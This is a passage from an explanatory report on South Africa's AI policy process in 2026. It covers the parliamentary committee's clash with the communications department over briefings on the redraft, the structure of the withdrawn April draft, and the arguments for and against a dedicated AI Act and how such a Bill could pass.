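A summons could even help the officials, because an official who answers under oath has protection that one who speaks without permission may lack. Anyone who penalises a person for giving evidence to a committee, or induces a person not to give it, faces up to two years in prison. The same maximum sentence applies to anyone who wilfully gives a committee false or misleading information, whether or not under oath, so an official who had not agreed the facts with the department beforehand would have had good reason to say little.

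Malatsi would face a different process, because the Act treats ministers as members of the Assembly. If he defied a summons, the Assembly would deal with him for contempt of Parliament, but one of its committees would first have to hold a fair inquiry. The Assembly could then reprimand him, order him to apologise, fine him up to a month's salary, or suspend him for up to 30 days if the contempt was serious or repeated and no lighter penalty would be enough. It could also refer the case to the national head of prosecutions.

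The committee could instead require a written report, which would be less confrontational, but the Act has no specific criminal penalty for ignoring such a demand. The full Assembly could strengthen the demand by passing a resolution that orders the minister to report, since a minister who wilfully disobeys a resolution of the House is in contempt.

The main later change to the Act, an amendment the South African Government published in 2019, does not affect any of this. It concerns disturbances in Parliament and members' freedom of speech.

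### What the department told the committee earlier in 2026

On 24 February, 29 days before Cabinet approved the first draft, the department's officials told this committee what the draft contained. They described 14 pillars, including ethical guidelines, safety and privacy, TechCentral reported. They said that a person should oversee decisions that AI makes about government services, and that developers should train their systems on data representing the whole population. They also called the European Union's rules concerning and South Africa's approach "the middle of the road".

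Mzekandaba reported that the officials also gave dates for the remaining stages and named regulators that would share responsibility for AI, including Icasa, the communications regulator, and the Information Regulator, which enforces the privacy law. According to Mzekandaba, Mlindi Mashologu did most of the talking, but TechCentral names Alfred Mmoto. Both are deputy directors-general.

The briefing was useful. MPs raised the draft's effect on jobs, the shortage of skills and the risk of delay, and some asked whether the department could finish sooner. Jordan-Dyani, the director-general, agreed that the department should review its dates. The briefing does not appear to have hindered Cabinet's approval.

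The department could fairly reply that the two drafts were at different stages. In February Mashologu told MPs that all five of the government's clusters had agreed to send the draft to Cabinet, so he could describe a text that was more or less settled. In November the team was still working towards its deadline, and anything an official described might have changed within a week. This weakens the February briefing as a precedent for discussing the redraft's contents, but not for reporting progress, since MPs need progress reports while the work is unfinished.

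In May, when no redraft existed, the department still gave the committee a month-by-month plan for producing one. The Citizen also quoted Malatsi as promising that the internal drafting team would continue to support the advisory panel, "ensuring Parliament retains a prominent role in finalising ...".

Malatsi's promise of a "prominent" role for Parliament is vague. He did not explain how a team of his own officials would give Parliament that role, and he set no date for it. A prominent role ought to mean more than an invitation to comment in 2027 along with everyone else, though he could argue that such an invitation would keep the promise. The committee does not have a prominent role in the drafting if it cannot find out how far the drafting has got.

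Van Rooyen had already reported the dates by November. If the officials refused to discuss even the dates, they were withholding from MPs information that was already available in the technology press.

### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the disagreement depends on what the committee wanted. Officials have a stronger case for withholding information the closer a question comes to the wording of the redraft.

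| What the committee could ask for | Best reason to withhold it | How good the reason is |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and the stage of the drafting | The officials had no permission | Weak, because the minister can give permission at once |
| How the department now checks references | Fairness to officials facing discipline | Good for names, weak for the method |
| The general direction of the policy | Ministers have not agreed on it | Fair, though officials discussed it in February |
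| The panel's written advice | Experts may be less frank if it becomes public | Good until Cabinet has decided |
| The text of the redraft | It is a working draft that Cabinet has not seen | Good until Cabinet approves it for comment |

The committee has a strong claim to the first two items. Parliament announced that the committee had already asked in May for the department's plan for a credible policy, and checking references is a large part of such a plan. Describing the method would not reveal anything about what Cabinet will decide.

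The other disagreement is about who has to answer. The lack of a mandate may fully excuse the officials, but it does not excuse Malatsi, because he can authorise them to speak. Under section 92(3), members of the Cabinet must give Parliament "full and regular reports concerning matters under their control". The redraft is under Malatsi's control until it goes to Cabinet, since the panel only advises him. There is no Cabinet discussion to protect yet, so he can tell MPs how the drafting is going without waiting for Cabinet.

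Section 92 sets no timetable, so a minister has some freedom to choose when to report, and the report may be in writing. If Malatsi had planned to brief the committee in December, once the drafting team had finished, a delay of a few weeks would be reasonable. But by November six months had passed since the May hearing, and a regular report would have told the committee that the Cabinet date had slipped and why. If Malatsi makes the committee wait until March after it has asked for a briefing, he will find it much harder to show that his reports are "regular".

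The officials also came to the meeting without a mandate, which is odd. Perhaps the committee raised the redraft unexpectedly at a meeting about something else, in which case the refusal was a small matter and a later briefing would fix it. But if the redraft was on the agenda, the department should have settled beforehand what its officials could say, or sent somebody with the authority to speak. That would be a failure by the department's leadership, and it would be unfair to blame the officials who attended.

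### The earlier disputes over the SABC Bill and satellite licensing

Malatsi and the committee had clashed before. In November 2024 he announced that he was withdrawing a Bill on the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC), the public broadcaster, while it was before Parliament. He thought it did too little to fix the SABC's funding. Sangoni Diko, the committee's chair, criticised the decision.

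The next dispute was about satellite internet. Companies that want certain telecommunications licences must be 30% owned by people from historically disadvantaged groups. In May 2025 Malatsi published a draft direction asking Icasa to accept approved investment programmes as an alternative. The change would make it easier to license Starlink, the satellite service of the American company SpaceX, which objects to selling a stake in its local business. Within days the committee called Malatsi in to explain, and the argument continued after he issued the final direction that December.

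In both disputes he acted first and members had to react, which helps explain why they want early notice of his plans. The disputes may also have led the department to expect a hostile hearing.

The two disputes do not explain the November refusal very well. Malatsi announced both decisions openly and defended them himself, and neither dispute was about whether officials had permission to speak. Officials also spoke freely at the February briefing, after both disputes had begun. The scandal over the fictitious references more likely explains their caution, since it came between the two meetings and led to the suspensions, though this is an inference from the timing.

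### What would settle the matter

The committee's invitation, the department's reply and a recording of the meeting would show what members had asked for and might show who had withheld the mandate. If it was Cabinet, or an official who believed that Cabinet's rules forbade any briefing, someone should produce the rule. The February briefing suggests that no such rule exists or that the department does not usually follow it.

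Malatsi could resolve most of the dispute with a letter authorising his officials to report on dates, reference checks and the panel's progress. The committee could hear about the policy's general direction in a private meeting if it can justify excluding the public.

Parliament has procedures for confidential material, though they don't always work smoothly. According to the Parliament of South Africa, in 2026 the acting police minister offered an investigating committee a report by the inspector-general of intelligence, on strict conditions and under Parliament's protocols. The report went to the Speaker, who returned it. The committee's chair had also written to President Ramaphosa to arrange a required consultation, but had received no answer by the end of the inquiry. An outline of an AI policy should be much easier to handle than intelligence material.

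If Malatsi refuses, the committee would do better to summon him than his officials, because he has the authority they lacked and the duty to report falls on him.

It is less clear whether a committee could force a department to hand over a draft before Cabinet has approved it. Section 56 has no exception for drafts, but a court might still protect Cabinet's ability to deliberate in private, and the 2016 and 2017 rulings did not deal with that question. A new court case would probably take longer than the wait until March. The Assembly could act sooner by adopting a rule requiring departments to report progress on any policy when a committee asks, but letting them withhold the text until Cabinet approves it for comment.

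## The case for a policy without a new AI law

Dumisani Sondlo, who led the department's work on AI policy, ruled out an AI law about six months before the first draft came out. "We are not going to go for legislation at all with this policy," he told GovTech 2025, a conference on technology in government. Daily Maverick's *SA’s draft AI policy drives ubuntu into the algorithm* reported the remark around the start of October 2025. Sondlo wanted to offer each sector a choice of ways to govern AI, such as risk-based frameworks and guardrails, with government bodies coordinating between sectors.

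His main reason was that the government was still learning. He called developing the policy "an act of acknowledging that we don't know enough".

The argument for flexibility is serious because an Act fixes definitions and duties that only Parliament can change, and lawmakers who don't yet understand a technology may fix the wrong ones. A department can replace a bad guideline much faster. Daily Maverick pointed out, for example, that the policy did not explicitly address AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An Act passed in 2025 might well have had the same gap, and Parliament would have had to amend it. But flexibility helps only if the department uses it, and the text it published the following April still had no section on agents.

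Sondlo's phrase "with this policy" may mean only that the policy itself would not propose a law, which would leave a later government free to propose one.

### How the withdrawn draft would have worked

The department's withdrawn draft did not propose a general AI Act, but it left much more room for new law than Sondlo had. In it, the department called the policy a basis for regulations and "potentially future AI legislation", and listed sector-specific laws as one of several options. In the part on privacy, the department proposed to "create legislation", without calling that an option.

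The department thought no single document could cover every use of AI, so the national policy would have set principles. Working groups for sectors such as manufacturing, energy and transport would then have turned these into plans with deadlines, measurable targets and budgets. *South African AI policy guidance and overview*, a summary by the law firm Michalsons, describes a combination of existing laws, existing regulators and new oversight bodies, with strict controls on high-risk uses and more flexibility for others.

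The department took the idea of risk levels partly from the European Union's AI Act. Its plan has four levels: unacceptable, high, medium and low. Its examples of high-risk uses include credit scoring, law enforcement, healthcare and systems that control water supplies or power grids. But the draft has no list of unacceptable uses and no test for deciding a new product's level. The department said it had kept some wording open so that industry and experts could help define the terms. That is reasonable in a draft for public comment, although many companies could not have told from it whether their products were high-risk.

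A bank that uses AI to decide on loans shows how the parts would have fitted together. Because credit scoring was a high-risk use, the bank would have had to:

- make a named official or entity accountable for the system
- test the system for bias
- tell applicants in plain language that AI had affected them
- explain decisions well enough for applicants to challenge them

An applicant the bank turned down could have gone to an AI ombudsperson, and a new AI regulator could have audited the system. The financial regulators would have kept their role and joined a National AI Regulatory Forum, run by the department, with the communications regulator Icasa, the Information Regulator, the Competition Commission and others.

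The department planned to do all this in three financial years:

- **2025/26:** finish the policy, publish draft rules on unacceptable risks and start writing guidelines.
- **2026/27:** publish the guidelines, bring in rules for high-risk uses, draft rules for the rest, adopt sector strategies, and begin to design and fund the new institutions.
- **2027/28:** carry out everything that remained.

This timetable was out of date when it appeared. The department was supposed to finish the policy in the first year, which ended on 31 March 2026, but it did not publish the draft for comment until ten days later. Rules for high-risk uses were due in the second year, the same year the department would begin designing the bodies meant to enforce them, so for a time there might have been nobody to enforce the rules.

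### Which parts would have needed a statute

The department proposed seven new bodies. It did not explain what legal powers each would need, so the last two columns below are inferences from the jobs it gave them.

| Proposed body | Its job | What it could do without a new statute | What would probably need one |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission, or AI Office | Coordinate policy and monitor progress | Nearly all of its job | Forcing companies to supply information |
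| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical governance | Give advice and publish opinions | Enforcing anything against a private company |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Audit systems, monitor compliance and issue certificates | Audit and certify companies that volunteer | Compulsory audits and penalties |
| AI Ombudsperson | Hear challenges to AI decisions and provide redress | Mediate when both sides agree | Binding orders |
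| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate those harmed by AI when liability is hard to determine | Pay from money in the national budget | A compulsory levy or a legal right to compensation |
| National AI Safety Institute | Advance safety research and write guidelines | All of its job | Nothing |
| AI-powered monitoring centre | Track the efficiency of services | Monitor the government's own services | Access to companies' data |

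The department suggested that the AI Office and the Ethics Board might be non-profit companies. The government could set up such a company without an AI Act, but the company could not fine a bank or order it to reverse a decision.

The insurance fund would have been the hardest to create without Parliament. Its model, the Road Accident Fund, is a statutory body that gets most of its money from a levy on fuel. The draft does not identify an equivalent source of money for AI. Only the finance minister may introduce the Bill needed to tax AI companies, so the committee could not do so itself. A fund that relied on the ordinary budget would have to compete with hospitals and schools for money every year.

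The draft also suggested licences for high-risk AI, again as an option. A licensing requirement has little effect if companies can ignore it, so this would need a statute too, unless a regulator already had the power to require licences in its own field.

The government could therefore have carried out the draft's coordination, research and guidance without a new law. Compulsory audits, binding redress and guaranteed compensation, which would matter most to the person whose loan the bank refused, would mostly have required Parliament to legislate.

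### The change of approach in July 2026

*Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that by late July the government had changed its plan and would instead provide guidelines, leaving individual sectors to write their own AI strategies.

"Radical" may be too strong a word, because the withdrawn draft already relied on sector strategies and national guidelines. In February, officials had also told the committee that the policy would be overarching and that sector-specific regulations would follow separately, as TechCentral and iAfrica's *South Africa to finalize national AI policy by 2027* reported.

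The bigger difference is in what the centre would do. Under the withdrawn draft, the department would have published regulatory requirements for each level of risk, and seven national bodies would have supported or policed the system. The July plan appears to limit the centre to issuing guidance and leave most other decisions to the sectors. It also refers to sector strategies, where the February plan referred to sector regulations. A strategy isn't binding in the way that regulations made under an Act are, so if officials chose the new word deliberately, they softened the approach.

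| | Withdrawn draft, April 2026 | Approach reported in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National level | Principles, guidelines and requirements for each level of risk | Guidelines |
| Sector level | Strategies from working groups that the government would set up | Strategies that each sector writes for itself |
| New national bodies | Seven | Unclear |
| New legislation | Possible in some sectors | Unclear |

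It is also unclear who would write each sector's strategy. The health department can follow its strategy with regulations where an Act gives it that power. An association of software companies could not issue regulations, and it would be writing rules for its own members. The choice will be hard to assess until the redraft is published.

The new approach has practical advantages. A misread X-ray and a wrongly refused loan are different problems, and the people who already supervise hospitals and banks know more about them than a new AI office would. The state would also have fewer institutions to pay for. But every sector would need people who understand AI. Malatsi told MPs in May that the government lacked the capability to lead policy in this field, and dividing the work among many ministries would spread the few experts even more thinly.

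Cabinet's aim of setting national ethical standards, which SAnews reported in June, could also limit how far sectors diverge. Sector strategies are compatible with such standards if every sector must meet them, but much less so if a sector can choose which to adopt.

### Sangoni Diko's case for coordinating existing regulators

Khusela Sangoni Diko, the committee's chair, made a related argument in her speech on 29 July. The withdrawn draft would have set up several oversight institutions, but she told the symposium that the committee considered the existing ones "sufficient" if they coordinated better. Mzekandaba reported that she named Icasa, the Competition Commission and the National Consumer Commission as regulators already having to deal with AI products.

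Commentators had expected the first draft to take the same line. In February, Baker McKenzie described a plan without a central AI regulator. The day before the draft came out, TechCabal's *South Africa chose flexibility over control in its new AI policy* (2026) contrasted South Africa's reliance on sector regulators with Bills in Nigeria and Kenya. Nigeria's Bill would require licences, audits and annual impact assessments for high-risk systems, and Kenya's would make non-consensual deepfakes a crime. The gazetted South African draft kept the sector regulators but added an AI Regulatory Authority, audits and impact assessments, with licences as an option. Its content was therefore closer to Nigeria's Bill than TechCabal suggested, though Nigeria proposed to put its rules into law.

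Sangoni Diko's argument is partly about speed. She recalled the long dispute over set-top boxes, the devices that let older televisions receive digital signals, as a case in which technology advanced while policymakers argued. She thought the country could not wait for a perfect framework. Existing regulators have the staff, budgets and legal powers that a new authority would need before it could open an investigation.

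She also told the audience that only 33 of 178 countries had enacted AI legislation, most of them in the European Union, whose 27 members share one AI Act. If her figure counts all 27, only six other countries had legislated, which makes South Africa's lack of an AI law look normal, though it doesn't show that the 145 countries without legislation were right to wait.

The forum she favours would bring together four bodies that deal with communications and media:

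- Icasa
- the Film and Publication Board, which classifies films and games
- the Information Regulator
- the .za Domain Name Authority, which manages South African web addresses

This is a narrow group for governing AI. It does not include two of the three regulators she had just named, the Competition Commission and the National Consumer Commission. It also lacks the financial regulators, even though credit scoring was one of the withdrawn draft's main examples of high-risk AI. The draft's forum, which included the Reserve Bank, the Financial Sector Conduct Authority and the Competition Commission, would have been better suited to the job.

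Her forum may also take some time to start. According to TechCentral's report of the February briefing, a regulators' forum was due in the second half of 2027. If this is the same forum, it does not yet offer a faster route than a new law.

Her speech supports only part of the case against an Act, because she also found a gap in the law. She argued that current statutes deal well with what goes into an AI system, such as personal data, and with what comes out, such as labels, but are "largely silent" on how the system gets from one to the other. Coordination between regulators cannot fill that gap, because it gives them no new powers. The gap may be smaller than she suggested, since the withdrawn draft identified an existing section of the privacy law as a tool for explaining automated decisions. But if she is right about both the institutions and the gap, the natural remedy is a law that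 gives existing regulators new powers without creating a new body. That could be an AI Act or amendments to the Acts they already enforce.

She added that policymakers could no longer "retreat behind closed doors" and expect rules to last for decades. Four months later, officials declined to brief her committee on the redraft.

### What the Democratic Alliance wants

Malatsi's own party, the Democratic Alliance, is further from Sondlo's position than its pro-business reputation might suggest. In its July 2026 policy paper, *Regulating and Leveraging Artificial Intelligence Under a DA Government*, the party wrote that the country "urgently needs to enact the appropriate enabling legislation to regulate AI". The party would establish a regulatory body and introduce laws on the ethical use of AI.

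The paper lists four areas that need binding rules:

- the governance of AI systems, where the party finds current copyright and patent law inadequate
- fair competition
- investment and accountability, especially over intellectual property
- constitutional rights, including protection against biased algorithms, fake news and the misuse of a person's likeness

The DA prefers rules based on the EU's risk levels. The EU bans a few uses, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour. It regulates high-risk uses strictly and imposes light duties on most others. The DA also wants mandatory labelling of AI-generated content.

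A Cyber Commissioner would oversee the development and enforcement of the rules. The DA had already proposed this office in July 2023, in a Bill to amend the Constitution. Such a Bill is much harder to pass than an ordinary Act because it needs the support of at least two-thirds of the National Assembly, far more votes than the party has. The paper concedes that the commissioner's mandate may need revising for AI and that the country may lack the skills to carry it out.

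The same paper criticises the government's earlier policy framework for overregulating the industry. The complaint is odd because the framework binds no company, and the paper's summary does not identify the offending rules. The two positions can still be consistent, since a party can want strict law for a few dangerous uses and very little for the rest. The DA argues that a tiered system would let the field develop "without unnecessary government interference".

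The DA wants guidelines and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. But it describes them as "interim guardrails" while legislation is under way, whereas Sondlo treated guidelines as the alternative to a law. The paper is therefore hard to cite in favour of having no new law, though it does not call for a single dedicated AI Act, so it is unclear whether the DA would support the committee's proposal.

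A party paper also does not bind a minister in a coalition. But if the redraft again avoids legislation, MPs could fairly ask Malatsi why his department disagrees with his party.

### The objection that the draft was too heavy

Some critics of the draft, including business figures such as Stafford Masie, wanted less regulation. Masie is a technology entrepreneur who once ran Google's South African office.

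The draft gives them some support. Besides creating the seven bodies, the department wanted to make developers of "all AI systems" assess how their products affect gender equality and human rights, with special attention to high-risk fields. Read literally, that would cover a three-person company selling an isiZulu homework app for children. Elsewhere in the draft, the department promised not to burden less risky applications and to treat start-ups flexibly, so the company could not have known which passage would apply to it.

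ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology developers, sent the department comments on 10 June, six weeks after Malatsi announced the withdrawal. It argued that small developers are the least able to bear compliance costs that do not match "demonstrated risks". This is plausible, because a large bank can spread the cost of an assessment over millions of customers. ACT has an interest in lighter rules, but it did not ask the government to stay out of AI policy, and it thought its members would gain a great deal from a clear national framework.

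Other critics, including Pillai (2026) in *SA's AI future is being written on the factory floor*, thought that business was moving ahead without the government. IT-Online reported that 59% of African companies were preparing to spend more than $50 million each on AI in 2026. That sample must consist mainly of very large companies, so it reveals little about small developers. Rapid adoption is also a weak argument against rules, because it would expose more people to any harm.

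David Tudor, the general counsel of the technology investors Naspers and Prosus, made a more careful version of the business case in August. In Prosus' *South Africa can do more than take a seat* (2026), he argued that countries would succeed through their institutions and professions more than through legislation. The EU had "legislated first and learnt afterwards", he wrote, while South Africa could learn first. He gave no example of how legislating first had hurt the EU. He also praised South Africa for choosing "rigour over haste" by appointing an expert panel before drafting, but the panel came after a first draft that contained invented sources.

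Tudor's experience also counts against part of the July plan. His companies work in more than 70 markets, and he described how difficult it is to sell similar products under different rules. If health, education and finance each write their own AI strategy, a South African start-up that sells one product to all three could face the same problem on a smaller scale at home. Common definitions in the national guidelines would reduce that problem and help the start-up more than the absence of an Act would.

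### The objection that guidelines bind nobody

Daily Maverick asked how the department would keep a flexible, non-legislative framework from becoming a "regulatory vacuum". Sondlo had insisted that an organisation could not blame a decision on AI and that "there must be a human who is held accountable". But without a law, it is unclear who would hold that person accountable.

Defenders of the approach can answer that guidelines often become binding in other ways. A regulator with the power to set licence conditions can make a guideline one of them. The withdrawn draft would have had Icasa require impact assessments from licensees that used high-risk systems. NGO Pulse's *The CIO's case for South Africa's AI governance model* is referring to this power when it argues that the existing regulators "have teeth".

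The state can also set conditions on the software it buys. If a provincial health department buys software that decides which patients a doctor sees first, it can write bias tests and human review into the contract, and withhold payment if the supplier fails to provide them. The withdrawn draft included procurement standards and would have held the public sector to a higher standard of explanation. These measures don't require an AI Act, and they would cover many of the decisions that affect poor South Africans most.

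The approach is weakest for companies with neither a sector licence nor a government contract. Suppose a firm sells private employers software that sorts job applications. The privacy law applies to the applicants' data, but a guideline recommending a bias test would not let anyone require the firm to run one. A careless firm could skip the test to save money, even if more responsible competitors ran it. Cases like this support the argument that constitutional rights require binding rules.

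Tudor wrote that governance becomes real when it changes a decision or an outcome and the organisation can produce evidence of the change. The government could apply this test to its own guidelines by asking each sector to report every year on who follows them and what changed as a result. The withdrawn draft provided for a review of the policy every three years, or sooner after a major shift in technology or law, but it did not set a level of non-compliance at which the government would legislate instead of relying on guidelines.

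## The case for a dedicated AI Act

TechCentral and Whitehead reported a proposal for an AI Act in November 2026, but very little about it is public. It is unclear who made the proposal, what duties the Act would impose, which regulator would enforce them, and what the penalties would be.

The proposed AI Act was probably not yet a Bill. Parliament of South Africa's *Proceedings on Bills* (2026) lists no Bill about AI among those before Parliament up to 21 August. Somebody could have introduced one in the following three months, but reporters would then more likely have called it a Bill. A committee member may have suggested that the committee write one, or an outside group may have asked for it. It is also unclear how far the committee has taken the idea.

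The idea of a dedicated AI Act predates the trouble over the policy's first draft. *A Comparative Analysis of the need for sui generis Artificial Intelligence legislation* (2024) compares the need for dedicated AI statutes in Kenya and South Africa. The paper comes from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya.

### The 2024 framework as a first step

The department has treated an Act as a possible outcome since August 2024, when it published its policy framework. Timcke, Schroeder and Haller write in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* that officials meant the framework to begin a process ending in "a National AI Policy or an AI Act". The department's own, more cautious wording put the policy first and did not promise a law.

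The framework has nine pillars, including talent development, digital infrastructure, research, and fairness. The OECD's summary also mentions human oversight of critical AI decisions and a code of conduct for people who work on AI. A code like that needs someone to enforce it. A statute gives a professional council the power to stop doctors from practising if they break the medical profession's rules, but no council has such a power over AI developers.

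Timcke and colleagues, of Research ICT Africa, praised the framework's emphasis on evidence. Their main complaint was that the department had not assigned specific responsibilities, explained how sectors would coordinate, or shown who would pay for new structures. They did not ask for an Act, but drafting a Bill would make these choices hard to avoid, because a legal duty is of little use until the drafters decide who enforces it.

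When the first draft came out in April 2026, Baker McKenzie (2026) described it as a roadmap that would inform future legislation. MPs who want an Act are therefore asking for an option the department had left open, although Dumisani Sondlo, its policy lead, had ruled out legislation "with this policy".

### What a statute could require

An Act could bind companies that have no sector licence or government contract, such as a firm that sells employers software for sorting job applications. It could require that firm to test the software for bias and keep the results, and require employers to tell applicants that software had ranked them. A regulator could demand the test results and fine a firm that had none. A rejected applicant could complain to the regulator or claim compensation.

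The regulator needs the statute as much as the applicant does, because a South African public body has only the powers that the law gives it.

Opponents of an Act can reply that job applicants already have legal protection. The Employment Equity Act bans unfair discrimination against them, whether a manager or a program screens them. Section 71 of the privacy law restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and rest "solely" on automated profiling.

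Both protections have a practical weakness. An employer who has someone click through the software's ranking can argue that a person made the decision and that section 71 therefore does not apply. An applicant must suspect discrimination before claiming it, but someone the software ranked 400th out of 500 gets the same email as every other rejected applicant. An Act would help most by making companies keep and disclose evidence that they have no reason to volunteer.

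According to Michalsons, the department acknowledged in the policy that South Africa lacked dedicated legislation and institutional capacity to address risks such as biased algorithms and unaccountable automated decisions.

Parliament could close much of this gap by amending the employment and privacy Acts. That would be a smaller job than writing a dedicated Act, and it would give the new powers to bodies that already have investigators. A dedicated Act is more useful where the same product is sold in several fields. Under separate amendments, a company that sells similar scoring software to banks, employers and landlords might face three definitions of high-risk AI and three duties to test. A dedicated Act could set a single definition and a single duty for all three fields.

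### Rights that need enforcement

Section 7 of the Constitution requires the state to "respect, protect, promote and fulfil" the rights in the Bill of Rights. Section 9 forbids unfair discrimination by private persons as well as by the state, and requires national legislation to prevent it. Supporters of an Act can argue that the state is not protecting people's rights if it knows AI may discriminate in lending or hiring and responds only with advice.

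This is a good reason for MPs to act, but it probably does not give them a legal duty to pass an AI Act. Parliament has already passed laws on equality and privacy, and a court would ask whether those are adequate before ordering anything more. In 2011 the Constitutional Court relied partly on section 7 when it held that the state must have a sufficiently independent anti-corruption unit, but it left the unit's design to Parliament. If a court found the protection against AI bias inadequate, it would likely also let Parliament choose how to fix it, which could include amending existing Acts.

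### A policy that a minister can withdraw

Malatsi withdrew the first draft with a single announcement. That was the right decision, but companies that had begun preparing for its rules on high-risk AI no longer knew what to prepare for. An Act would not depend on one minister in this way. Only Parliament could repeal it, although a court could strike it down, and people could sue under it even if the minister had lost interest.

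The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a draft policy against a finished law, and a Bill can also be withdrawn. One of the 2026 Bills to amend the Public Procurement Act reached Parliament in March, and Parliament recorded its withdrawal on 3 July. However, Parliament still lists the SABC Bill as "revived" 21 months after Malatsi announced that he was withdrawing it. It is unclear why, but a minister seems to have less control over a Bill than over a draft policy.

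Signing an Act does not guarantee protection. The president signed the privacy law in 2013, but most of it came into force only in July 2020. The government could delay an AI Act in the same way unless MPs write a starting date into it.

### The University of Cape Town thesis

Nokuthula Olorunju, an attorney, argues for binding rules in her University of Cape Town (UCT) doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence, Bias and the Rule of Law*. UCT was due to award her a PhD in commercial law on 8 September 2026. She analysed existing law and legal theory and compared several approaches to regulation, according to ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026).

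Her argument starts from the harm AI can do in a country with South Africa's history. A system trained on past lending or hiring decisions can learn the racial and gender bias in them and apply it to new applicants. She is also concerned about deepfakes, data breaches, mass surveillance, and systems not trained on South African data.

She then argues that existing legislation, ethical principles and self-regulation are not enough. Principles lack the force of law, and companies that regulate themselves can choose the principles that suit them. For example, a lender that already writes clear letters might promise clear language but not independent bias tests.

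South Africa already has many laws, but Olorunju says misuse can continue because of fragmentation, weak implementation and legal silos. These problems leave regulators with overlapping or conflicting mandates and the public unsure who is responsible for what. She said that a gap that can be exploited "most probably will be".

She turns to the Constitution for a common standard because it is the supreme law, which every regulator and every Act must respect. On that basis she proposes what she calls a hybrid framework, which IT-Online set out in most detail:

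- The state would clarify conflicting mandates and create an oversight body with experts from several disciplines, without duplicating existing structures.
- Organisations that develop or use AI would have to show that they comply with human rights standards, and remain accountable for a system throughout its life.
- The public would get clearer rules, assessments of AI systems and a way to complain about misuse.
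- Information about AI would be available in all 12 official languages.

Accountability throughout a system's life requires checks after launch as well as before it. For example, a bank that retrained its loan software on new data would have to make sure the software still treated applicants fairly. Olorunju does not want compliance to become an annual "tick-box" exercise.

Finally, she concludes that no country has a perfect model, so each should start with what it can realistically implement.

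The thesis does not address the department's work, but TechCentral observed that its conclusions conflict with the redraft's light-touch approach. If every sector writes its own strategy, as the government planned in July, the overlaps Olorunju describes could multiply. The advisory panel should be able to find her argument easily, since she is a research fellow at Research ICT Africa, the institute of panellist Alison Gillwald. There is no sign that the proposal before the committee came from Olorunju.

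A few days before the reports from Parliament, Olorunju wrote in *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation* (2026) that the country "is not lacking in laws" but lacks "uniformity and coherence". An opponent of an Act could use that line to argue that regulators might only need to coordinate better, which is close to what Sangoni Diko proposed in July. Her best answer is that better coordination would not give a regulator the power to order a bias test, which only Parliament can grant.

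Her proposal is weaker on who would be in charge. Asked which constitutional institutions could help to regulate AI, she replied, "Honestly, all of them". Involving them all could reproduce the confusion she criticises unless the law names a lead regulator and sets out how to resolve disagreements between institutions. It is also unclear whether her oversight body could impose fines, or whether she wants a single AI Act instead of several amendments. Her thesis supports binding rules well, but it supports a single statute much less clearly.

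### Who can introduce an AI Bill

Section 73 of the Constitution lets a minister, a deputy minister, or a committee or individual member of the National Assembly introduce a Bill in the Assembly.

Malatsi could introduce a dedicated AI bill with Cabinet's approval. The department's staff and the government's lawyers could draft it, and ministers' backing would help it through the Assembly. But Cabinet has not yet settled its AI policy, so he is unlikely to introduce a bill soon.

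The committee could write a Bill itself. Under the Assembly's rules, it would first have to ask the Assembly for permission. It would then draft the Bill with Parliament's own lawyers and consult the public. This route does not depend on the minister, but members would have to do without the department's expertise if officials still had no mandate to help.

An individual MP does not need permission to introduce a Bill, because the Constitutional Court struck down that requirement in 2012. The MP must first publish a notice with either a summary or the draft Bill. Alan Beesley did this in August 2026 for a Bill to amend the public procurement Act, and invited comments, in the Government Gazette's *Notice of Intention to Introduce a Private Member's Bill* (2026). In the same issue, G. Michalakis gave notice of another Bill to amend that Act. An MP can therefore put a full text before the committee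 quite quickly, but winning a majority vote for it is much harder.

The ANC cannot pass an AI Act alone, since it no longer has a majority. But the Democratic Alliance called for AI legislation in its July policy paper, so the two largest parties in the coalition might support the same Bill if they could agree on the regulator.

Parliament can legislate before the policy exists. Section 55 of the Constitution lets the Assembly initiate legislation, and neither that section nor section 73 requires a Cabinet policy first. Governments usually write the policy first to settle their aims before drafting legal duties. If Parliament went first, Cabinet would have to fit the redraft to the Act. MPs would also risk duplicating or contradicting work that the department had nearly finished, so they have good reason to insist on a progress report before drafting.

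### From introduction to signature

A Bill that starts in the Assembly goes through these stages:

1. **Classification.** Parliament decides whether the Bill affects the provinces. The Electronic Communications Amendment Bill, which does not, took 26 days from introduction to classification in 2026. An AI Bill with detailed rules for schools or hospitals might be different, because provinces share responsibility for both.
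2. **Committee.** Members invite public comment, may hold hearings, and go through the text and any amendments.
3. **National Assembly.** The whole Assembly debates the Bill and votes.
4. **National Council of Provinces.** A committee of Parliament's other house considers the Bill before that house votes. If the Bill does not affect the provinces, the Assembly can pass it again despite the Council's objections. If it does, a mediation committee tries to settle the disagreement.
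5. **President.** The president signs the Bill or, if he doubts that it is constitutional, sends it back to the Assembly. If his doubts remain, he can refer it to the Constitutional Court.

The Parliament of South Africa's record shows how much the total time can vary:

| Bill | Introduced | Position on 21 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Water Resources Infrastructure Agency amendment | April 2025 | Signed, with assent recorded in May 2026, after nearly 13 months |
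| One-Stop Border Post Bill | September 2024 | Passed after 23 months and awaiting signature |
| SABC Bill | 2023 | Not passed |
| Copyright Amendment Bill | 2017 | Passed, but before the Constitutional Court |

The border post Bill is probably the best guide to the minimum time an AI Act would realistically take. It creates a new law, as an AI Act would, whereas the water Bill amends an existing one. An AI Bill would attract more lobbying than a Bill about border posts. The committee's recent work also suggests a slow process. The Parliament of South Africa (2026) set the extended deadline for written comments on the Electronic Communications Amendment Bill at 21 September, five months after Malatsi tabled it.

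Two years is almost all the time this Parliament has left. The next general election is due in 2029, and unfinished Bills lapse when the Assembly's term ends, unless the new Assembly revives them. A Bill introduced in March 2027 that moved as fast as the border post Bill would pass in February 2029. If the committee waits for Cabinet's final approval of the policy before drafting, its Bill may well not pass before the election.

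### Whether an Act would be too slow

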